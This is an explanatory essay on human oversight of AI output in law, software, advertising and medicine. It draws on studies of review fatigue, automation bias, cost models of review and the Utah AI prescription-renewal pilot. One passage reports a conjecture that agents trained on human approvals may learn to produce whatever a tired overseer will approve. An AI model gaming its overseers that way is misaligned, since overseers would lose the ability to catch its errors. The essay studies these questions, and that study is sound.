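# Human Oversight of AI Output When No One Reviews It: Law, Software, Advertising and Medicine

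## What a human check on AI output is, and what it means to remove it

Human oversight of AI output means that a person supervises what an AI system produces and has the power to change or stop it. The most familiar form is review, in which someone examines a particular output, usually before it takes effect. Professions reviewed their own work long before AI, because juniors, contractors and tired experts also make mistakes. But generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, and AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, can produce work faster than anyone can read it carefully. Some of that work now reaches courts, live computer systems, the public and patients without review, or after a review too quick to catch errors.

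### Who customarily checked the work

At a large American law firm, a junior lawyer researches a court filing and finds legal authority for each claim, a senior lawyer reworks the draft, and one of them signs it. The signer vouches for the contents, so a lawyer who declines to sign stops the filing. In *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, Kahn (2025) reported the litigator Chris Kercher's account of how this work has changed at the firm Quinn Emanuel, where an AI model now writes the first draft and junior lawyers vet it. The junior lawyers are still responsible for the accuracy of every citation. Law also has a later check that the other three professions mostly lack, because the judge and opposing lawyers read the filing, and the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find fault.

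On a typical software team, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change to a colleague. The colleague reads the altered lines and can keep the change out of the version customers use by withholding approval. Many coding agents add an earlier check by pausing to ask the user's permission before a risky step, such as deleting files. The person who wanted the work done then also has to oversee it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the main difficulties of overseeing agents.

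An advertisement usually went from an agency's creative director to the client's marketing staff and, if it made claims about health or money, to a lawyer. Any of them could hold it back before it ran. They considered taste and the client's reputation at least as much as truth.

When a patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets, a clinician approves or refuses the renewal before the pharmacist dispenses them. This check is strong on paper, but according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with only a limited look at each patient's recent test results. Most states also let a pharmacist supply an emergency refill when the prescriber can't be reached. The office acknowledges that precise national data on the depth of these reviews are scarce, and it supervises an AI renewal program that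 looks better if the existing check is weak. Even so, in all four professions, the fair comparison for an unchecked AI output is the check as people actually performed it.

### In, on and over the loop

A human is *in the loop* when they must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when they watch the AI act by itself and can step in. A human is *over the loop* when they set the system's aims and review its overall results, without following individual cases.

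Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two by what happens if the person does nothing. They call a required approval a "gate" and a power to intervene a "switch". Suppose one system publishes an advertisement once a manager clicks "approve", and another publishes it after ten minutes unless the manager objects. The two screens may look almost alike, but if the manager goes to lunch, only the second advertisement runs.

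A person on the loop may watch live and have a chance to stop an output, or may read the logs a week later, when they can only improve future outputs. Baum and Laux do not draw the line by elapsed time. If a company holds a week's decisions until someone has reviewed them, that person can still stop each one.

Utah's renewal program shows how a single service can move between these arrangements. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which Doctronic's chatbot renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. (Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could mean far more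 reviews.) In the first stage the doctor is in the loop. In the second, the doctor may review the record just as carefully, but the prescription has already gone to the pharmacy, so the most the doctor can do for that patient is get in touch. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Associated Press, July 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals.

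The state office sits over the loop. It receives monthly reports and can demand changes to the program. In May it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. One such decision protects every future patient who would have asked for that drug, with less work than reviewing each case. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that the weakness of this position is that harm to an individual comes to light late. They recommend combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with approval in advance only for the most consequential cases.

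### Review in name only

A review is in name only if the person who approves the output lacks the time, the information or the authority needed to find an error.

Time is the easiest to calculate. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose employee reviews about 300 AI proposals a day about customers' loans, including proposals to freeze an account. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each. Whether a reviewer has enough information is harder to see from outside. A doctor who has only the pharmacy's record of past refills cannot know that a patient's kidneys have weakened since the last refill, however long the doctor spends on the review. On authority, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that making people responsible for preventing harm while denying them the means to do it creates an illusion of control.

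A reviewer who approves every output, sound or faulty, in effect provides no review. Everything that would have gone out without the reviewer still goes out, only later and at greater expense. The reviewer is in the loop, since nothing goes out without their approval, but that approval doesn't depend on what the output contains, so it protects no one from faulty output. Baum and Laux conclude that a system can have a human in the loop and still lack human oversight, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review an AI's answers to students, adopts the same view.

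It is difficult to tell a reviewer who approves everything from a good one by looking at approvals, because a careful editor who receives a hundred sound drafts will also approve all of them. The careful editor would have treated a bad draft differently, but the approval log doesn't show that.

An empty review may also do harm if other people become less careful because they believe somebody is checking. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with greenwashing, for invoking a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They doubt that "human in the loop" fits any of the decision systems that dominate today. That seems too sweeping, since doctors in the Utah pilot did overrule some of the AI's recommendations, but the suspicion is a reasonable starting point wherever the phrase is the only evidence of review.

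### The jobs a check can do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who require a human in an automated process rarely say what the human is for. They list nine possible purposes, including preserving jobs and supplying someone to blame. Four purposes matter most in the professions considered here.

The first is finding errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, an automated system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It accused people of fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The case suggests how often an automated system can be wrong when nobody reviews its output. The gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed, because the two sets of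 cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a high error rate for a process that includes human review.

Judging whether an output suits the case is a different job, because an output can be correct in general but wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, even though it is correct under that assumption. Similarly, a slogan can be truthful and well written, yet the client would never want to run it.

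A check may also settle who must answer to a court, a regulator or an employer if things go wrong. And it may give the affected person a human to appeal to, who can hear an objection, give reasons and reverse the decision. MIDAS failed badly at this last function too, because it sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor and treated silence as grounds to proceed.

Removing a check can take away one of these jobs and leave another in place. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief without reading it has stopped looking for errors, but the court still knows whom to punish. A software company that stops having a second programmer read changes may still catch many errors through automated tests, but it loses the colleague who would have asked whether a change belonged in the program at all.

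Fully automated prescription renewal would preserve some parts of a human check better than others. Patients would still have some access to a person, because the chatbot transfers difficult requests to a doctor and, according to Healthesystems' summary of the program's rules, pharmacists may refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician. Judgment of the individual case seems more likely to be lost. Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months, and gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The chatbot asks about such changes, but it relies on the patient to know about them and report them.

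Responsibility was a separate dispute. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. A state can assign responsibility to a company by rule, and a company can try to avoid it by contract, whether or not a person reviews the AI's output.

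The reverse separation, in which a person still carries the responsibility after losing any real ability to find the error, is more troubling. Crootof and colleagues recall that Boeing at first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that the training materials gave pilots too little information about it.

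### Measuring how well a check finds errors

Two rates measure how well a reviewer finds errors. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects. The *false correction rate* is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects or makes worse.

Suppose an AI system approves 100 renewals, of which 10 are unsafe. A doctor stops 7 of the unsafe ones but also refuses 9 of the 90 sound ones, so the catch rate is 70% and the false correction rate is 10%. The *AI-alone output*, which is what the system produces with no human editing, has 10 bad results. After the doctor's review there are 12: 3 unsafe renewals and 9 wrong refusals. Whether the review was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It probably was if a wrong refusal leads to a phone call and an unsafe renewal leads to a hospital stay. For a batch of cheap advertisements,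 a review with the same two rates might not be worthwhile.

The rates at which a reviewer catches faults and spoils good work tend to rise together. Crootof and colleagues observe that trying to identify more of the cancerous lesions in a set of skin photographs typically means flagging more harmless ones as well. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for signs of trouble that continues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A reviewer who acts on less evidence therefore does more of both. Better information or more time can improve one rate without worsening the other.

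How often a reviewer agrees with the machine does not establish either rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The other 9% may have been errors that the doctors caught or sound renewals that they refused, and the 91% may include errors that both doctor and AI missed. Doctronic analyzed reported disagreements and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These analyses cannot cover mistakes on which doctor and AI agreed.

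Finding those requires an independent standard. One method is the *planted error*, a known fault put in front of reviewers to measure how often they notice it. Another is the *sampling audit*, a close review of a random share of outputs to estimate the overall error rate.

Automation bias and approval fatigue both lower the catch rate. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. *Approval fatigue* is the fall in attention as a person answers many similar requests for approval, and Mitchell and colleagues associate it especially with agents that keep stopping to ask. Some designers try to counter automation bias with *cognitive forcing*, which makes people reason for themselves, for example by having them answer before they see the AI's answer.

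### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can study any kind of reviewer in a laboratory, where they know the right answers. Outside the laboratory, the evidence varies by profession, largely because of who keeps the records. Most usage records come from software, where coding tools can log each request for permission and each reply. These logs show how often and how fast people approve, but seldom whether they should have. Medicine supplies most of the trials, partly because a later test or diagnosis can settle who was right. Products can still come into use before the trials are done. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the program began.

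In advertising, the companies that sell automated tools also hold most of the data, so much of what outsiders know comes from the results those companies choose to announce. Exceptions include an online trial of AI-made beauty advertisements by professors at New York University and Emory University, which Kahn describes. In law, the evidence comes from court records, usually because a judge or an opponent has looked up a citation and found that the case does not exist. Those records establish that unchecked work reached a court, but not how often unchecked filings contain errors, because nobody has counted the filings that had no errors or whose errors went unnoticed.

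## Theory: why checking weakens as AI improves

When an AI system makes fewer errors, a reviewer finds fewer of them per hour. Each hour still costs the same, and the reviewer still spoils some good work. This would be true even if the reviewer's attention never slipped, and attention tends to slip when there is little to find.

### When a review pays for itself

Review is worth having when the errors it stops would have cost more than the good work it spoils and the reviewer's time put together. For one output, the condition is:

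error rate × catch rate × cost of an error > share of sound outputs × false correction rate × cost of spoiling one + cost of the reviewer's time

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors but spoils 2% of the sound outputs. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors and spoils 19 of the 950 sound outputs. With a better system that has a 0.5% error rate, the same reviewer catches 3 of the 5 errors and spoils about 20 of the 995 sound outputs. If an error and a spoiled output do equal harm, review does more harm than good once the error rate falls below roughly 3%, and at 0.5% it does over six times as much harm as good.

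In many jobs, though, an error does far more harm than a spoiled output. If it does 100 times as much, and a spoiled output counts as one unit of harm, review prevents 3,000 units and causes 19 with the weaker system, and prevents 300 and causes 20 with the better one. Not counting staff time, review prevents far more harm than it causes in both cases, and it would remain beneficial until the AI made only about one error in 3,000 outputs.

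Review stops being worthwhile much sooner once staff time is counted. If a spoiled output costs $10 and an error costs $1,000, review is worth about $29.80 per output with the weaker system and $2.80 with the better one, before paying the reviewer. A firm that pays reviewers a dollar a minute can therefore afford almost half an hour per output with the weaker system, but less than three minutes with the better one. A careful ten-minute check that saved money with the weaker system now loses money, even though the reviewer is just as good as before.

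*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for deciding which machine-read entries a person should check. Review is worthwhile if the chance that the entry is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance of an error remaining after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. Because L varies between entries, no single confidence threshold suits them all. The paper adds that a practical version may need to allow for errors that reviewers introduce. This correction is substantial at low error rates. In the example above, 20 of the reviewer's 23 changes to the better system's work make it worse.

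How long a check takes depends on the job. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), figures pulled from documents take much less time to check than to produce, so full review can be worthwhile, but work that is mostly judgement takes nearly as long to check as to do. One profession can involve both kinds of check. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, but has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument.

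A better AI is still worth choosing even if people check it less. With no review, its output contains only 5 errors per thousand, compared with 20 per thousand from the weaker system after review.

### Effort follows the odds

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed catch rate, but reviewers decide how long to look. Lijo (2026) models that decision in *Counting the Bandages*. A draft contains at most one defect that matters, and a longer look is more likely to find it, with diminishing returns. In the main example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours of somebody's time. To minimize the total time lost, a reviewer should stop checking once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty.

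When the AI is still above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets through defects in 0.85% of drafts, however good or bad the AI is. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the best plan is to spend about 12 minutes on each, which catches 92% of the defects. If 1% are faulty, the best plan is to spend 50 seconds, which catches 15%. The better AI saves the reviewer a lot of time, but clients receive just as many faulty drafts. A low catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to a good AI rather than a sign of carelessness, provided the reviewer knows the error rate and counts the full cost of a miss.

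Reviewers often don't bear that cost, so their employers have to give them a reason to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. The worked example suggests why. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of 1,000 outputs works 33 minutes for every error caught at a 5% error rate, and more than five hours at 0.5%, so a bonus for each catch would have to be ten times as large to reward the same effort. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may rationally let the AI run alone, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, even when a vigilant person working with the better AI would produce the best results.

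They see more promise in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report data consistent with this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and the best policy was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to humans.

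Volume also limits review, however willing the reviewer is. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the hours reviewers have. One person who works 40 hours a week and spends 15 minutes on each check can review 160 outputs a week. If AI lets colleagues submit 480 a week, the reviewer must either leave two thirds unread or spend only five minutes on each. The supporting evidence comes from patent offices and doesn't involve AI. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less often valid.

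### What automation leaves to people

The worry that automation undermines the people who supervise it is much older than generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated the work because they considered human operators unreliable. That left the operators with the tasks the engineers couldn't automate, which were watching for faults and taking over when something went wrong.

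Taking over from the automation is the hardest part of an operator's job, because the plant is usually already behaving strangely. It takes more skill than normal running, yet operators who only watch get no practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the problem is a fault in the plant or their own last correction. Knowledge also fades without use, so classroom teaching is no substitute for practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

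Monitoring the computer is no easier. The company installed it because it decides faster and better than the operator, so the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Only part of this applies to the review of AI output. A lawyer checking a brief has hours rather than seconds, and can find out that a cited case is fictitious without being able to write the brief. Sudden takeover is mainly a problem for people who supervise agents acting on live systems. The point about practice applies more easily, since junior lawyers who vet AI drafts instead of writing their own are in much the same position as the second generation of plant operators.

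### Why people miss rare faults

Bainbridge relied partly on experiments on vigilance that Norman Mackworth began publishing in 1948. People watched for brief, occasional signals and detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) ranks the decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is disputed. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking.

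People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a separate problem from time on the job. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

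Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things, but people wanted more evidence before saying a target was there when targets were rare. Misses therefore go up while false alarms typically go down, so both rates in the cost formula change.

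Suppose that, at the 0.5% error rate, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 40% and the false correction rate from 2% to 1%. In every 1,000 outputs, the reviewer now catches 2 errors instead of 3 and spoils about 10 sound outputs instead of 20. If a missed error and a spoiled output are equally harmful, this is an improvement. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, the net value of the review drops from 280 units to 190, where one unit is the harm of a spoiled output. A reviewer's growing reluctance to object therefore does damage where missed errors are especially harmful, which is where firms most want a reviewer.

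Laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. Smaller studies also reported bigger effects, a possible sign that weak results went unpublished. In some search tasks that Caruso and colleagues describe, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. But *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found it in 60 participants who received no feedback. Those who saw targets on 10% of trials missed a larger share of them than those who saw targets on half. Most of the study's analyses attributed the bulk of the difference to people thinking about something else.

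*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with 16 people, set out to show that supervisors daydream more when machines are more reliable, but found no such link. Older research on automation gives better support to the broader claim that checking weakens as machines improve. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The link is less clear at work. In *Understanding Is Key*, railway signallers who intervened often differed from those who rarely did in how well they understood the automation, but its reliability did not distinguish the two groups. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people with highly reliable aids generally make faster and more accurate decisions than people with poor ones, even if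 they are less vigilant.

Most of these experiments involve quick judgements about shapes, dials or scans, whereas checking code is slower and takes more reasoning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed a visible test, and two contained a silent defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants missed most of the silent defects, even though four of the six solutions were faulty. So rarity can't be the only reason people overlook an AI's mistakes.

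Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct solution came in between. Alertness may fade quickly once the agent gets something right. But those 11 cases came from six people, and across the whole study, participants who had already seen a visible failure caught no more silent defects than those who had not.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

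Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent generates plans, reasoning and actions faster than the person overseeing it can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts. Handing over the work also deprives them of the practice through which they learned to judge it. They add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may come to produce whatever a tired person will approve.

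The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others. A study of experienced programmers, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, directly supports the claim about shortcuts. The programmers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The claim that agents outpace their users holds for only some deployments. In a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, although ten steps can still produce more code than people are willing to read.

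The evidence for approval fatigue is thinner than its popularity suggests. The paper cites an engineering post by Anthropic, an anonymous online guide to coding with agents, a working paper, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several drones. Boredom from watching drones and weariness from constant prompts might both lead to inattention, but they are different problems and probably need different remedies.

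To support their claim about the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of doctors and essay writers who used AI, and on work from the 1990s about operators who lost track of what an automated system was doing. This evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that people who oversee agents become worse at catching an agent's errors. The coding experiment partly tests this. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, which supports the premise that good oversight needs skill in the work itself. But Dissanayake and colleagues found no relation between how many defects people caught and how much experience they said they had with agents. However, a one-off comparison of 36 people could easily miss a slow decline in skill.

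The training loop is a conjecture, and the paper presents it as a potential one. Studies in which people preferred AI that flattered them make it plausible, but nobody in the work the paper cites has observed the whole loop.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that authorizing an agent's actions is more demanding than evaluating search results. That is fair, but the objection has some support. In the coding experiment, detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions turned out. Practice may account for part of the increase, but people still seem able to improve when someone shows them what they missed, and few reviewers of AI output ever get that feedback.

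### The scaling paradox

A better AI lets more errors reach the public only if checking weakens faster than the AI improves. For instance, if the error rate falls from 5% to 4% while the share of errors caught falls from 60% to 40%, the errors that escape rise from 20 to 24 per thousand outputs. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when a person would let checking weaken that much.

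In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours, C. Each project takes a set-up time, t₀, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends a time t reviewing the result. Nobody can tell in advance which outputs are wrong, so every project gets the same review. The number of projects that succeed is:

(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

Here s is the scale of the AI, roughly the computing power behind it, and α is how well scale translates into success at this kind of task. The worker knows s from the model's version or price, but may misjudge α. Review can repair a failed output and never spoils a good one. The reviewer's chance of fixing an error doesn't depend on what made the AI fail. This assumption favors review, since errors that look right are probably both easier for the AI to make and easier for the reviewer to miss. A success is worth one unit and a failure is worth nothing.

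As the AI improves, a worker who judges α correctly spends less time on each project and takes on and completes more projects. A worker who underrates the AI also gains as it improves, but more slowly, because they spend time on needless checking. But if a worker overrates α by enough, a better AI leads to fewer successful projects over some range, and at some point in that range the worker would do better with no AI.

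The example below applies the formula to a worker who has 100 hours, spends one hour setting up each project, and overestimates α about threefold.

| AI's success rate alone | Worker's belief | Review per project | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | Correct | 69 minutes | 47 | 32 |
| 10% | 28% | 39 minutes | 61 | 32 |
| 20% | 50% | None | 100 | 20 |
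| 20% | 20% (correct) | 49 minutes | 55 | 36 |

The AI becomes twice as good between the second and third rows, but the worker's output falls by more than a third. Output would have risen if the worker's belief had been accurate.

The AI in this illustration is poor. Under the formula, the worker should review nothing once the AI actually succeeds half the time, so overrating it beyond that point does no further harm. That rule would be absurd for prescriptions, and it follows from a limitation of the model, which assumes that a failure does no harm beyond the wasted time. If the harm from a failure were instead 100 times the benefit of a success, the worker should keep reviewing until the AI succeeded about 99.5% of the time. Overconfidence could then do damage with much better systems than the ones in the table.

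Qi and Wang offer no data of their own. They cite an experiment by Merali in which gains from larger models were smaller in multi-step agent work, but the experiment doesn't show that misplaced trust was the cause. They give reasons to expect people to keep misjudging AI. Its performance varies from task to task, new models arrive within months, and people who overrule an AI often never learn whether it was right. Lijo tested a related prediction on AI reviewers, not people. When a reviewer was told that the drafting AI made errors at a tenth of its true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

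Correcting such a belief takes much of the checking that a good AI was supposed to save. In Lijo's main example, a firm must audit 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect, all on the same kind of task, before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to stop reviewing. The count starts again when the firm switches to a new model.

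## Experiments that compare AI alone, people alone and both together

An employer considering dropping a human check needs to know whether a person's work on the AI's output makes it better or worse. Many experiments don't show this. Some give an AI tool to one group of workers but not another, which shows whether the tool is worth buying. Others compare the AI with unaided people, which shows whether the AI or the people do better alone. Researchers can find out whether the person adds anything only if they grade the AI's own output by the same standard as the joint work.

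Whether combining people with AI appears to help can depend on the comparison. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled the results of 106 experiments. It found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Those experiments used AI systems that are now old, so the averages are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern has appeared again with newer models.

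### Professionals with weak and strong models

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online research platform Prolific. Screening rejected about 90% of applicants, and nearly half of those who passed had at least five years' experience in their field. They did short professional tasks, such as analyzing a statistical test or evaluating contracts with suppliers. Some worked without AI, and the rest were given one of 13 randomly assigned models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Experts in the same professions graded the work from 0 to 7.

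For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also collected answers from the models alone. People alone averaged 3.52 on these tasks. People with AI averaged about 4.34, with little difference between models. The AI-alone scores varied much more by model, averaging 3.3 to 3.7 for the weaker models and 5 to 6 for the stronger ones. The best models scored above 6.

People working with a weak model did better than either did alone. People working with a strong model did better than they would have without help, but much worse than the model alone. If the model could have written a report that scored 6 and the person handed in one that scored 4.3, the employer paid for about 25 minutes of professional time and got a worse report than the model could have written alone.

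Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the strong models' output. The grades don't quite establish this, because they are averages from separate sets of answers, and Merali did not track how people changed individual drafts. Some participants may have spoiled an excellent answer. Others may never have seen an answer worth 6, because they pasted in only half of the assignment, asked for an outline, or wrote most of the report themselves. On average they rated their use of the AI at 3.59 out of 5, so they could have done plenty of the work unaided. The right fix for a firm depends on the cause. People should edit less if they are spoiling good drafts, but if they are asking for the wrong thing, the firm could give the AI the whole assignment and still have somebody review the answer.

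The pay scheme makes the result more puzzling. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it scored 5 or more, so anyone with one of the best models could probably have doubled their pay by submitting its answer unchanged. Merali suggests that people worked up to a fixed standard of quality and then stopped. But the average score was about 4.3, below the bonus threshold, so if they were aiming for a standard, many misjudged it. Perhaps they couldn't tell a 6 from a 4. A reviewer with the same difficulty would have no good way to decide which outputs to change.

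Merali's estimate of the plateau is based on 167 graded submissions from people who used AI on these tasks, or about 13 per model. Ten times as much computing power in training changed the grade for people and AI together by an estimated −0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. Across 109 AI-alone answers from 11 models, the same increase raised the grade by an estimated 0.51 points, with a similar margin. People may therefore have passed on some of the improvement in the models, but very probably not all of it, because the difference between the two estimates is about two and a half times its standard error.

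In another of Merali's regressions, grades on the same tasks rise by almost 0.4 points for each year of progress in the models. Part of that rise is the benefit of having any AI at all, because the regression treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. The result therefore contradicts the plateau less than it seems to.

Each year of progress in AI models cut the time people took by about 8%. Base pay per minute rose 81% for people with AI, but their average time per task fell by only a little over two minutes, which could be due to chance. These two figures can both be right if some people finished very quickly, because a few very short times greatly raise an average of pay per minute. Those people may have submitted the AI's answer nearly unchanged, though Merali doesn't report whether they did.

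The tasks took 20 to 60 minutes, and participants had a plain chatbot without the tools that current agents use. More fundamentally, most participants were writing with an AI rather than checking its finished work, so the result may not apply to review. In one task that came close to review, managers had to use two International Monetary Fund documents to correct the many wrong figures in a junior analyst's report on investing in Greece. Merali classed this task as "agentic", meaning that it needed several steps or outside tools. Having an AI raised grades on the agentic tasks by only 0.27 points, which could be chance. Merali didn't collect AI-alone answers for these tasks, so the finding that people made strong AI work worse doesn't cover the task most like review.

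### Legal research

Kahn describes a comparison from late 2025 in which the evaluation company Vals AI set legal research questions for lawyers and for four AI products. The lawyers could use digital search tools. Vals scored the answers for accuracy, for authoritativeness and for appropriateness, and every product came out ahead:

| Who answered | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | 69% |
| ChatGPT | 74% |
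| Midpage | 76% |
| Alexi | 77% |
| Counsel Stack | 78% |

ChatGPT was the only general-purpose product in the test. It was the most accurate of all for many types of question. It lost points for authoritativeness and appropriateness but still beat the lawyers on both. The lost points matter in practice because a correct statement of the law is of limited use in a brief until somebody has found an authority for it that the court will accept.

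Critics faulted Vals for leaving out several of the best-known legal products, including Harvey, Legora, CoCounsel and Protégé, and all the other leading general-purpose models. These omissions matter to a law firm choosing a product, but they don't change the finding that the lawyers did worse than every product Vals tested.

The comparison is less helpful to a firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers, because none of the lawyers in it worked with an AI. The junior lawyers who check AI drafts at Quinn Emanuel could be very valuable even if the AI would outperform them in a direct comparison, since finding a bad citation takes less skill than writing the brief.

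Who vets AI output may matter more than whether anyone does. Chris Kercher, a Quinn Emanuel litigator, told Kahn that senior lawyers often get the most out of AI because they can quickly tell whether an argument is sound and whether it would persuade a particular judge. Michael Truell, who runs the coding company Cursor, made a similar point about experienced programmers, citing a University of Chicago study of Cursor's users. If they are right, a flat average like Merali's could hide the difference between skilled people who improve strong drafts and less skilled people who make them worse. Kercher and Truell both have reasons to praise these tools, and they were discussing general usefulness rather than error detection. Still, advanced programmers in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught far more hidden defects than beginners did, which is consistent with their view.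 Firms that leave vetting to their most junior staff may therefore be giving it to the people least able to do it well.

### Advertising

Advertising is easy to study by experiment because anyone can run two ads and count the clicks. Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared beauty product ads made by human experts, AI-modified versions of those ads, and ads made entirely by AI. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the fully AI-made ads had click-through rates (the share of viewers who click) up to 19% higher than the experts' ads. *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, an earlier version of the work that Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) presented at a conference, reported the same pattern.

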